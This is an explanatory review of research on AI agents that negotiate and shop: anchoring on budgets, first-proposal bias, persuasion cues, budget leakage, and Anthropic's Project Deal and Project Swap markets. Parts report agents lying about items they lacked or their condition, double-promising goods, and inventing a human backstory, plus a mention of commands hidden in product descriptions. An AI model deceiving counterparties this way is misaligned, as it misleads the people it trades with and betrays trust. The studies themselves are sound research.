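Some of the older agents paid more than the retail price, mostly when their budgets exceeded it. In the transcripts that Zhu, Sun and colleagues examined, this often happened after the buyer revealed its budget at the seller's request. The seller then asked for an amount close to the budget, and the buyer accepted. The paper includes two versions of the buyer's instructions, and only one tells the agent not to reveal its budget unless necessary, so the buyers may not have been disobeying instructions.

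Paying the inflated price was a mistake because the buyer's instructions included the retail price, so these cases are better evidence of anchoring than a correlation between first and final prices. But the agents may also have treated staying within the budget, which their instructions stress repeatedly, as their only goal. GPT-4.1, o4-mini, o3 and both DeepSeek models did not overpay.

The average discount also fell by almost nine percentage points as the agents' budgets grew. Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a buyer with $24,296 needs a 10% discount to buy the Camry at all. But the researchers saw agents accept any price within the budget, especially when the budget was at or above the retail price and no discount was needed. This resembles people's tendency to negotiate worse when they concentrate on their limit, and these agents had no target price.

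The opposite failure, haggling for too long, looks less human. Some buyer agents kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its final one, until the talks reached the 30-round limit. Qwen2.5-7B did this most often, mostly when its budget was low. A person would probably have lost patience or left to do something else, but the agent lost nothing by going another round.

Newer models still tend to settle before they reach the best price. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), agents run an online shop for a simulated year and buy their stock from suppliers. On a scale where accepting the supplier's first quote scores 0.50, Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 worst with 0.60. No model bargained a price down to the supplier's own cost. Only 73 of 12,060 concluded negotiations with honest suppliers ended without a deal. Agents also never returned to 10.9% of the negotiations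 they had opened, which looks more like forgetting than a bargaining style.

### Dearer recommendations for wealthy principals

An agent may spend more freely even without a stated budget. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models identical requests from 32 invented people and let the agents look up each person's finances, job, health and other details. The agents recommended five options from a fixed list of 200 flights, health insurance plans or doctoral programmes, and did not haggle.

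Eight of the models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier people. For flights from Denver to Chicago, the average price gap was $92 with GPT-5.5 and $198 with Claude Opus 4.8. When the agents had to infer wealth from the person's emails alone, the gap was on average a third as large.

Recommending more expensive flights to rich travellers may sometimes be good service, since they may well prefer a better seat, but not when they have asked for the cheapest flight. For such requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy people and $128 to people with low incomes. With GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was only about $20.

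A price cap in dollars nearly eliminated the gap for most of the capable models. But Priyanshu and colleagues set the cap so low that it excluded three quarters of the options, which left the agents little room to treat people differently. The experiment with large budgets suggests that a generous cap might narrow the gap much less.

### Taking the first acceptable proposal

Real shoppers also have to choose a seller. At Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market. Customers' agents search for Mexican restaurants or contractors, message the businesses' agents, receive priced proposals and pay for one. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

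Each customer wants certain items and amenities, such as a plate of crispy flautas at a place with live music. An order is worth twice its average price to the customer if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. If the flautas cost $11 on average, a customer who buys them for $10 at a restaurant with live music gains $12, while one who pays $10 at a restaurant without it loses $10.

When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. But increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was.

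Every model chose the first proposal it received 60% to 100% of the time, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The advantage was only 4.5-fold with GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Businesses in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from lowering their prices.

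People also often take the first option that is good enough, which the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. Bansal and colleagues warn that models trained on traces of human behaviour may inherit such biases, but another of their tests suggests that the market's structure is responsible. When three identical businesses appeared together in search results, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among them about evenly. The models evidently don't favour whatever comes first in general, but fail to wait for other proposals when they can already pay for one. A marketplace could test this explanation, and perhaps solve the problem, by holding proposals until several have arrived and then showing them together.

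Nobody appears to have repeated the test of arrival order on models released in 2026. The closest newer evidence is about the order of options in a list. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose among real New York hotels 3,600 times, showing each choice in two orders. Five small, weak models took the first-listed hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to what the hotels offered, but their preferences differed widely. Given identical choices, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini at $393.

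### Persuasion and false claims

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses lie in their descriptions, using fake awards, invented reviews and false warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was practically unaffected, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B paid the dishonest businesses more often, and the last two responded especially to fake awards and reviews. Qwen3-14B seldom managed to pay anyone, so its results are weak evidence of how well it resists manipulation.

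A real award is useful information about a restaurant, so responding to one is not necessarily irrational. But these agents had instructions to find a business that met all the customer's requirements at the lowest price, and awards were not among the requirements.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much such sentences are worth to a seller. They showed models two equivalent products at the same price, added a sentence to one description, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For a $130 pair of headphones, GPT-4o accepted a premium of about $17 for a sentence calling the pair a best-seller with over 10,000 customers. These are the premiums for headphones, as a percentage of the price:

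| Sentence | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-selling model, over 10,000 customers | 12.9 | 1.8 | 9.8 | 13.4 |
| Recommended by audio experts | 19.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it | 22.3 | 7.6 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| Only a few left in stock | 1.6 | 0 or less | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A model may pay only a small premium even when the sentence influences its choice. Claude Sonnet favored the pair that experts recommended when prices were equal, but it is very sensitive to price and switched to the other pair once the recommended one cost slightly more.

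The third sentence is the best test for an inherited bias. The rival product's description stated the same fact differently, saying that 1 out of 10 buyers returns it, so only the wording can explain a difference in choices. People are known to show such framing effects. GPT-4o showed a large one and Llama 3.3 70B none, although both learned from human text. Claims of scarcity, a standard sales tactic for human customers, barely worked on any model. Buecheler and colleagues had no human comparison group, and most of the models they tested are old, but the uneven pattern suggests that agents do not inherit every human weakness.

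Agents can also make false claims. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market in which 100 agents traded for a month, then put another model in charge of 20 of them for a week. With ordinary instructions, these 20 agents did not have the item or had overstated its condition in 15.4% of their sales. When they were instructed to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% for GPT-5.4. The agents' average simulated earnings rose from $20 to $33 a week, mostly from selling goods they never had.

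All five models that Wang and colleagues tested also tried to promise one item to several buyers, even with ordinary instructions. Human sellers sometimes do this on purpose, but the agents may have lost track of what they had already promised, since the platform did not reserve an item when the seller accepted an offer.

### What a shopping conversation reveals

The way an agent shops may reveal the buyer's budget even if the seller never asks for it. Alavi and Nozari tested this with wireless headphones. A buyer's agent talked for up to four turns with a seller's agent that had five pairs in stock, priced from $50 to $400. The buyer's agent received either a description of the shopper with no dollar amount, or a maximum budget with a strict order to keep it secret. The shoppers had six different spending limits, from $50 to $500, and each limit was tested in 60 conversations with each type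 of instructions. A separate agent then read each conversation, without a price list, and estimated the most that the buyer would pay. All the agents used Claude Haiku 4.5.

The $100 shopper was a recent graduate in a first job who was trying to save money. The $300 shopper was a music enthusiast with a comfortable career and good speakers at home. These are the average estimates for the two levels:

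| What the buyer's agent received | $100 shopper | $300 shopper | Difference | Slope for all six levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description | $104 | $377 | $273 | 1.00 |
| A secret budget | $155 | $211 | $56 | 0.21 |
| A description, with personal cues later removed from the conversation | $112 | $366 | $254 | 0.93 |

The slope is the average change in the estimate for each extra dollar that the shopper would pay. If one shopper would pay $200 more than another, a slope of 1.00 makes the estimate $200 higher, so a seller could easily tell them apart, while a slope of 0.21 makes it only $42 higher. The estimates for these two shoppers differ by more than the slopes imply because each slope is fitted to all six levels.

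For the last row, another copy of the model deleted everything that identified the shopper, such as job, hobbies, possessions and remarks about money, but kept the questions about products and the reactions to prices. The estimates hardly changed. An agent shopping for a graduate student wondered whether a $90 pair was worth $40 more than the cheapest one. Agents shopping for an audiophile asked about technical details and did not object to the $400 pair. Alavi and Nozari attribute the leak to role coherence, meaning that the agent acts the part of the person described.

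Much of the leak nevertheless depended on how the descriptions talked about money. When Alavi and Nozari rewrote them without any financial words, the slope was still 0.85, but that figure depends heavily on the $500 shopper, a retired recording engineer whose average estimate was $520. The average estimates for the $50, $100 and $300 shoppers were $142, $130 and $236. Without the $500 level, the slope falls to about 0.45, compared with 0.37 for secret budgets, so the reworded descriptions of the other shoppers revealed only a little more than a secret budget did.

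The researchers also set the dollar levels from their own idea of what each type of person would pay. Of two other descriptions written for the $300 level, the one of an investment analyst led to an average estimate of $290, and the one of an audio engineer led to $480. An audio engineer who is short of money could therefore face a price meant for a rich one. The same model produced and interpreted the conversations, so it may have interpreted its own hints more accurately than another company's model would.

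The experiment does not show what the leak would cost. The seller could offer at most a 10% discount and was told not to ask about budgets unless the buyer brought them up. This made the budget easier to keep secret than in the haggling experiment, where sellers asked directly.

### What the defences cost

Alavi and Nozari propose three defences, which they did not test. Each gives up part of what makes a personal agent useful:

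- An intermediary could turn the description into a generic request before the agent that talks to the seller sees it. A frequent flyer might then get headphones that hurt after three hours. If the request mentions long flights, it again contains a clue to what the shopper would pay.
- The agent could present a different persona in each session. Its behaviour would become inconsistent, and a persona unlike the principal could lead it to the wrong product.
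- A service could combine many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a particular person. Sellers could then no longer tailor an offer to a returning customer.

They argue that instructions alone cannot stop the leak, because removing the personal cues afterwards made little difference. But they did not test an agent told to disguise its principal's type, for example by asking about both cheap and expensive models. Their results also suggest a simpler protection. The principal could give the agent a list of required features and a secret budget, without personal details. A generous budget may make the agent bargain less, so the principal should probably add a target price well below the limit.

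### Human-like conduct and faults in the machinery

Sellers exploit an agent's human-like behaviour when they use favourable wording, anchor the agent to its own budget, or infer how much a shopper can spend from how the agent shops. These risks are hard to remove because the agent has to read what sellers write about their products and know something about the person it is shopping for. A more resistant model helps against persuasion, but a model that plays its role better may leak more about the shopper.

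Exceeding a budget, haggling without end and paying for the first proposal look more like technical faults than human habits, and ordinary software can prevent much of the damage. It can block payments above the limit, end negotiations after a set number of rounds and make the agent wait for several proposals. Commands hidden in a product description, which have no human counterpart, are harder to stop because a language model receives its principal's instructions and the seller's text in the same form.

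## Attempts to train or design better bargaining

To get the principal a better price, developers have to train the model, give it better guidance, or let another program choose the offers. Software that blocks payments above the budget does not improve the price.

These attempts also help explain the habits. If an agent stops making generous offers once training rewards it for its payoff, the generosity was a default that training could remove. If the habit survives, it may raise the agent's payoff in that game, the reward may be too weak, or the model may lack the skill to do anything else. A habit that disappears could still have come from either pretraining or post-training, because training on a reward can overwrite habits from both.

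### Rewarding the money saved

*Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes the training of a buyer's agent, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It bargained with a copy of the original model, which software prevented from selling below its cost. The reward for a purchase was

reward = (budget − price) / |budget − cost|

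If the budget is $22,000 and the seller's cost is $18,000, the model gets a reward of 0.5 for a price of $20,000 and 0.75 for a price of $19,000. It gets 0 for a failed negotiation and −1 for an offer above the budget. The model attempts each negotiation several times, and training makes the choices in its higher-reward attempts more likely.

Before training, the buyer usually opened with an offer close to its entire budget. Its opening offers fell sharply over the first 12 training iterations, so training could remove this habit. During the next eight, it demanded too much and many negotiations ended in deadlock. It then learned to close deals again and kept improving until about iteration 60. The researchers attribute the later progress largely to persuasive language, but the buyer was also learning when to concede, which could explain part of it.

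The trained buyer won more of the surplus than models over ten times its size. Its skill carried over to stronger sellers it had not faced in training, and to hostile ones.

This kind of reward does not include the seller's gains. A buyer that takes 85% of the surplus but closes only half its deals earns a higher average reward (0.425) than one that takes 40% in every negotiation (0.40). Yet with the first buyer, half the total surplus is lost and the seller's average share is 7.5%, compared with 60% with the second. The reward is also the same whether the buyer persuades honestly or lies. Anthropic's report that training in business skills had contributed to dishonesty in an earlier Claude model suggests that the risk of training agents to lie is real.

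Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller that negotiates with several buyers but has too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. Untrained models tended to concentrate on the buyer with the highest early bid, even though another buyer might have had a larger budget. After training on surplus, the seller tested more buyers before choosing one, including when it faced new buyer styles and budgets. Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness to agreeableness from post-training. But pursuing the highest bidder is not especially agreeable, and the improvement from training on surplus does not show where the habit came from.

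### Copying a stronger bargainer, then learning from rewards

Bergemann and colleagues trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, in two stages. They used the same game as in their comparison of five models, with private price limits and up to ten rounds.

The researchers first had copies of DeepSeek-R1 bargain with each other, selected suitable conversations and split them into turns. The Qwen models learned to produce each turn from the ones before it. In the second stage, each Qwen model bargained against GPT-4.1 as buyer or seller, with eight attempts per situation, and learned from a reward of up to 2.5 points. It could earn half a point each for writing valid commands, for commands that ran without errors, and for consistency, such as not accepting a worse offer than one it had already refused. It could earn up to 1 more point for its share of the surplus.

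These are the results against GPT-4.1 in the 400 cases where a deal could benefit both sides. The last column counts failed negotiations as zero.

| Model and role | Stage | Deals closed | Share of surplus in deals | Share with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B buyer | Before training | 97% | 23% | 23% |
| | After examples | 72% | 45% | 32% |
| | After rewards | 96% | 22% | 21% |
| 14B seller | Before training | 97% | 39% | 38% |
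| | After examples | 49% | 58% | 29% |
| | After rewards | 99% | 40% | 40% |
| 8B buyer | Before training | 70% | 22% | 16% |
| | After examples | 86% | 41% | 35% |
| | After rewards | 70% | 20% | 14% |
| 8B seller | Before training | 80% | 33% | 26% |
| | After examples | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| | After rewards | 78% | 32% | 25% |

Examples of tougher bargaining were enough to change how much the models conceded and to make them adjust to an item's value. Against o3-mini, which neither model had faced in training, the 8B buyer originally won 2% of the surplus when its reservation price was in the lowest fifth and 26% when it was in the highest fifth. After the examples, those shares rose to 32% and 40%.

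The effects differed by role. The 14B seller became so selective that it lost half its deals and earned less, while GPT-4.1's share, counting failed negotiations, fell from 59% to 21%. The 8B buyer more than doubled its own share but also closed more deals, so GPT-4.1's share fell by only about three points. Training an agent to claim more therefore doesn't always harm the counterparty much.

The reward stage undid nearly all the earlier gains. Bergemann and colleagues argue that it taught the models to close deals at any price, because walking away never earned any surplus reward and a deal could. That explanation fits the 14B seller but not the other three rows, where the share of surplus with failed negotiations included fell after the reward stage, even though the surplus part of the reward measures roughly that share. The 30-billion-parameter buyer also earned nothing for a failed negotiation,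 yet it learned to bargain harder. The points for valid and consistent commands may have outweighed the surplus, or the training may have gone wrong in some other way. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that models stay generous when rewarded for their payoffs.

The reward also scored both a sale at a loss and a sensible refusal as zero for surplus. When no deal could benefit both sides, the 8B seller sold below its limit to GPT-4.1 in 4% of cases before training, 0.5% after training on examples and 4% after the reward stage. Against o3-mini, the final figure was 6.5%. Bergemann and colleagues suggest explicitly penalizing such sales. They say the models began to open more aggressively and concede gradually late in the reward stage, but give no opening prices or concession rates for the finished models.

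### Feedback during the negotiation

A better prompt can also improve bargaining without retraining the model. Before trying this, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, tested for anchoring by setting the seller's opening price for a camera at $550 or $520. In a third version, the buyer made the first offer. These are the average final prices:

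| Buyer's model | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $445 | $432 | $423 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470 | $455 | $435 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481 | $476 | $486 |

Raising the opening price by $30 raised the final price by $5 to $15, though the increase may have come partly from sellers holding out for more rather than from buyers anchoring on the opening price. Making the first offer did not help Gemini 1.5 Flash.

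Small models sometimes took back concessions. In one transcript, GPT-4o-mini offered $480, then $475 and $450, then returned to $480 before the two sides agreed. People's offers generally move toward a settlement, so this looks more like a failure to track the negotiation than a pattern inherited from people.

Oh and colleagues then built a score for buyers, called MERIT, from three quantities that normally lie between 0 and 1:

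score = 1.01 × saving + 0.88 × movement + 1.10 × match

Suppose the camera costs the seller $400, the buyer would pay up to $500, and the seller first asks for $550. At a price of $450, the saving is 50/100 = 0.5 and the movement from the asking price is 100/150 = 0.67. If the buyer gets exactly the product it wanted, the match is 1 and the score is 2.20. The weights come from 180 people who chose the better of two negotiations. The score predicted their choices better than profit did (0.80 compared with 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

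A buyer that pays the full $500 still scores 1.40, while a failed negotiation appears to count as zero, so the agent has a strong reason to agree. That may suit someone who badly wants the camera but not someone who can easily buy one elsewhere.

A buyer's agent with this score as feedback in its prompt estimates the seller's cost and calculates how good a price would be. Six newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, bargained over single products with DeepSeek-V3.2. Their average score rose from 1.58 with ordinary prompting to 1.75 with feedback, and they closed about 96% of deals either way. In the camera example, that gain is worth about $10. The test favours the method because it uses the same score as the feedback. However, a separate language-model judge also usually preferred the negotiations with feedback from the buyer's point of view.

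Oh and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B on negotiations that people had preferred. Its score stayed at about 1.33 when buyers were offered a single product, but rose from 0.99 to 1.46 when they could choose among several, mainly because it reached a deal in 93% of negotiations instead of 65%. The benefit carried over to other market conditions and to an unfamiliar seller, although the training examples came from only one of nine simulated conditions. In that condition, either side could mislead the other, and the score does not penalize deception.

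### Agents that know what the other side wants

Cosentino and colleagues changed what agents knew and how they had to plan, without retraining them. Copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, model, warranty and delivery date. Some received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The results below use a scale where 0 is the worst acceptable contract and 1 is the agent's ideal.

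| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted mainly helped the buyer. Sellers moved their offers toward what they believed the buyer preferred, while buyers moved theirs away from what they believed the seller preferred. When the buyer and seller wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, and sellers that conceded did not get a noticeably higher price. General agreeableness cannot fully explain this, because the same model played both roles. Role coherence might explain it, if the model imitates a salesperson who tries to please customers.

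Requiring agents to state a demand with every concession did not make agreements more efficient, and it may have prevented some deals. Among informed agents, the failure rate rose from 13% to 20%. With 100 negotiations in each condition, chance could explain that rise. Even two identical conditions without the requirement, in which neither side knew the other's priorities, had failure rates of 13% and 5%.

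Rewarding agents for the value of the whole contract might teach them to ask for something in return. The training experiments with Qwen3 buyers and sellers did not test this, because their agents bargained only over price.

### Bargaining programs against language models

Older kinds of software can choose offers without a language model. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) entered nine such programs in a simulated freight market, where shippers pay carriers to transport goods. Every shipper negotiated with every carrier at once, exchanging only offers. A matching procedure then used the agreed prices to pair each shipper with at most one carrier, so a carrier that had reached a deal could still lose it to a cheaper rival.

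The fixed-rule program opened close to its target and conceded in ever smaller steps. The optimiser fitted a line to the counterparty's past offers, estimated how likely the counterparty was to accept each price, and chose the offer with the best expected result. The imitator learned to copy the optimiser's offers and predict when to accept. Two other programs learned from rewards, one in isolated negotiations and the other against rivals.

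The table shows average margins for some of the carrier programs and, in brackets, the share of negotiations that won them a customer. The margin is the price minus the route's reference price, and failed negotiations count as zero. In the scarce markets, one side had seven programs instead of nine.

| Carrier's program | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | $99 (79%) | $112 (84%) | $65 (62%) |
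| Learner trained in isolation | $90 (62%) | $142 (84%) | $41 (16%) |
| Optimiser | $84 (80%) | $114 (91%) | $64 (69%) |
| Simpler optimiser | $80 (79%) | $79 (87%) | $75 (76%) |
| Learner trained against rivals | $29 (92%) | $36 (93%) | $36 (92%) |
| Fixed rules | −$46 (93%) | −$19 (93%) | −$62 (94%) |

In the balanced market, the top four were statistically tied. When carriers were scarce, the learner trained in isolation beat every rival. Its payoff-trained strategy failed when shippers were scarce. Competitors took most of its customers because it had not learned in training that a rival could take an agreed deal. The learner trained against rivals kept its customers but earned little, which de Avila-Armenta and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the information available in training and in the tournament.

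As shippers, eight of the nine programs finished within $86 of each other in the balanced market, and no differences were significant when carriers were scarce. The fixed-rule program lost money as a carrier but had the second-highest average profit as a shipper.

de Avila-Armenta and colleagues also tested nine language models in a smaller market. These models lost 32 of 36 comparisons with the optimiser and the imitator and won none. The best, Llama 3.3 70B, earned the highest average profit of any shipper ($1,264), but its lead was not significant. DeepSeek-R1 70B almost always ran out of time on the researchers' single workstation. All nine models are far behind the leading ones of late 2026, so the result says little about current agents. The researchers also work for a company that develops freight-negotiation software.

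### A program for the price and a model for the words

A principal could let such a program choose each offer and have a language model write the message that goes with it. The program would never exceed the limit or take back a concession. The model would not need to know the reservation price, so it could not reveal that price outright. The tournament did not test this arrangement because its agents sent no messages.

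Oh and colleagues tested a simple version, OG-Narrator, which earlier researchers had developed. It raises the buyer's offer in equal steps from 50% to 100% of the budget, whatever the seller does. In single-product negotiations with the six newer models, it closed only 36% of deals and scored 1.00 on average, compared with 96% and 1.58 for ordinary prompting. If those averages count failed negotiations as zero, however, it did better in the deals it closed, scoring about 2.75 per deal compared with 1.64. The Bayesian agents in the coloured-chip game were also refused often and still earned the most, but a refusal there did not end the game.

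A rigid schedule of offers can lose a deal that was possible. In the camera example, a buyer with a budget of $500 and ten offers starts at $250 and adds about $28 each time. Its first six offers are below the seller's cost of $400, so an impatient seller may leave before the seventh, at $417. A program that responds to the seller's offers, like the tournament's optimiser, might avoid this, but neither study combined one with a language model.

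The choice of model to write the messages mattered even though the schedule set the prices. Against the same seller, OG-Narrator closed 77% of single-product deals with Gemini 3 Flash, 67% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% with GPT-OSS-120B. With the first two, it scored higher than the feedback method (2.12 compared with 2.00, and 1.86 compared with 1.78). Some models may have made more formatting errors, but the wide range suggests that the messages can determine whether the seller stays long enough to be offered an acceptable price.

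## Agents trading real goods and company contracts

In most experiments on negotiating agents, the products are invented and nobody can lose more than part of a small bonus. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has let agents trade its employees' own belongings in two markets and has put an agent in charge of a small shop. Some companies already use software to negotiate with their suppliers. Trading real goods can reveal mistakes that a simulated payoff would hide, such as buying something that the person the agent represents already owns. It also makes results harder to measure, since nobody knows exactly what an old snowboard is worth to its owner.

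### Project Deal

For one week in December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco took part in Project Deal, a market for used goods. Anthropic published the results in April 2026. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each person had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for purchases and sales. The agents posted listings, negotiated in ordinary language and closed deals on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The people they represented could not step in or approve anything.

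Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods. In two of the markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus or the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants later met and exchanged the goods. They learned which market was real only after completing a survey about all four.

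The same set-up could produce quite different amounts of trade. The four markets together had 782 deals. Figures in the blogger dgallitelli's summary of the study's technical appendix add up to 364 deals for the two mixed markets, which leaves 232 for the second all-Opus market. That is a quarter more than in the real one, which had the same people, goods and model.

### What a weaker agent cost

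Anthropic compared Opus with Haiku in several ways. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the choice of model had no effect.

| Measure | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per participant | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price of 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku in the other | +$3.64 | 0.011 |
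| Price of the same item when Opus sells (all markets) | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item when Opus buys (all markets) | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

These differences are substantial given that the average price was $20.05 and the median was $12. The 69 participants made 782 deals across four markets, so the average person made just under three sales and three purchases per market. At that rate, having Haiku handle both selling and buying would cost a person roughly $15 in a week, not counting losses from missed deals.

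People were assigned models at random, and many had each model once, so differences in what people owned or wanted cannot explain the gap. The last two rows are less certain than the rest because, as Anthropic points out, the completed deals were not a random selection, and Opus may have found better trading partners as well as bargained better. The price gap therefore doesn't measure bargaining skill alone, though this matters little to a principal, who gets the money either way.

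The sale of a lab-grown ruby shows how such a gap can arise. Opus opened at $60 and sold the ruby for $65, while Haiku opened at $40 and came down to $35. The opening prices were $20 apart, but competition among several buyers also helped Opus.

According to dgallitelli's summary, the average prices in the two mixed markets were:

| Seller's model | Buyer's model | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
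| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

Each row covers a different mix of goods, and a few expensive items could move an average by several dollars. The averages are therefore weak evidence that Opus sellers overcharged Haiku buyers and had no advantage over anyone else. The comparisons of identical items are more reliable.

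Weaker agents also paid more and sold for less in simulated haggling. Anthropic has a financial interest in the finding, since it sells both models and charges more for Opus. dgallitelli notes that the company did not preregister its analysis and has not released the data.

### Did the losers notice?

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. On another seven-point scale, people rated their satisfaction 0.217 points higher when Opus had represented them, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.378).

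The average fairness rating may hide a disadvantage. If one end of the scale meant that a deal favored the seller and the other that it favored the buyer, someone whose agent sold for too little and paid too much might rate the sale 3 and the purchase 5. Their average would be 4, the same as for someone who thought both deals were fair.

Anthropic also asked people to rank the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had arranged. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus result higher and 11 ranked the Haiku result higher. Coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven about 35% of the time (sign test, p = 0.345).

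The test is too small to support headlines claiming that the losers don't notice. With 28 people, the result is significant only if at least 20 prefer Opus. Even if two thirds of all users could tell the difference and ranked Opus higher, a test of this size would reach 20 only about 38% of the time. The observed 61% is compatible with a true figure from about 41% to 78%. If the true figure were 61%, a test would need roughly 170 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the preference.

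The ranking also measured more than price, since a person may prefer the set that contains the lamp they wanted even if their agent overpaid for it by $3. Only 61 of the 69 participants answered the ranking questions and 52 finished the survey, so the opinions of some of the least interested participants are probably missing.

In one respect, though, the survey made the loss easier to notice, because participants saw all four results side by side. Someone whose broken bicycle had sold for $65 in one market and $38 in another could compare the two prices, while an ordinary user would see only the $38. Researchers could test whether ordinary users notice the loss by showing each person one result and asking them to guess whether a strong or a weak model had negotiated it.

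According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, Michelle Vaccaro, an organiser of the international negotiation competition, thinks capable agents could give bargaining skill to people who could never afford a representative. She also thinks the gap in bargaining power will grow if the best agents go mainly to people who already have the most resources. Users who cannot tell a good result from a poor one would have little reason to switch to a better agent, which makes a wider gap more likely.

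### Agents that wrote like people

In the bicycle sale, two agents split the difference. The buyer's agent represented an employee called Rowan, who had asked for it to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. It announced that it wanted any kind of bike and had up to $100 to spend. Another agent offered a folding bike that needed repairs for around $75. The buyer's agent praised the seller, complained about the holes in its boots and proposed to "meet in the middle at $55". The seller suggested splitting the difference at $65, and the buyer's agent accepted.

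The price of $65 is the exact midpoint between $75 and $55. The cowboy agent's description of $55 as the "middle" is odder, because the agent had made no earlier offer and so $55 wasn't halfway between two offers. The agent used the phrase as a person might, to make a low bid sound reasonable. People are known to favour the midpoint, so the exchange looks human, but it doesn't show that the habit cost anybody money, because the seller's lowest acceptable price is unknown. Anthropic does not report how often its agents split the difference.

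The cowboy also disclosed its whole budget in its first message. Everybody in this market had received the same $100, so this gave away less than usual, but the seller still learned that the buyer was willing to spend all of it on a bicycle.

Rowan's agent kept up the act in other listings, mentioning drought and existential dread while selling a toy dog. Sustaining such a role through a negotiation supports the idea of role coherence. But the agent was explicitly asked to play this role, so its behavior is evidence that the model follows instructions well, and only weak evidence of what the model does when nobody has asked for a character.

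A better example of an inherited pattern comes from two agents arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog. One agent apologised for replying late and explained that it had been busy moving to a new home, where it now had a "conversation-starting chair situation". Anthropic calls these details confabulated, and suspects that the agent was playing a person chatting online and had lost sight of its position as an AI acting for someone. People who reply late often write this way. The other usual explanations fit less well, because the apology won no concession, the rules did not call for an excuse, and agreeableness alone would not have led the agent to invent these details.

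Agents did not always pass themselves off as people. One bought 19 ping-pong balls for $3 and said that "my human" had allowed it to choose a gift for itself. The two exchanges suggest that the same model can speak as the person in one conversation and as the person's agent in another. The invented move did not harm the counterparty, but an invented rival offer or a false account of an item's condition would.

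Another agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The choice matched his taste, but the agent had no information about what he owned and could not ask him.

### Project Swap

Missing information was also the main problem in Anthropic's next market, Project Swap, whose results it published in September 2026. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away. Each talked with Claude about their reading for about five minutes, then sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. Realtid reported 201 participants.

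The participants also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could check how well the agents understood them. An agent's ranking agreed with its participant's on 61% of the 45 possible pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but an agent would still choose the wrong book from a random pair about four times in ten. These mistakes may matter less than their frequency suggests, because the hardest pairs to get right are often those where the person has only a slight preference.

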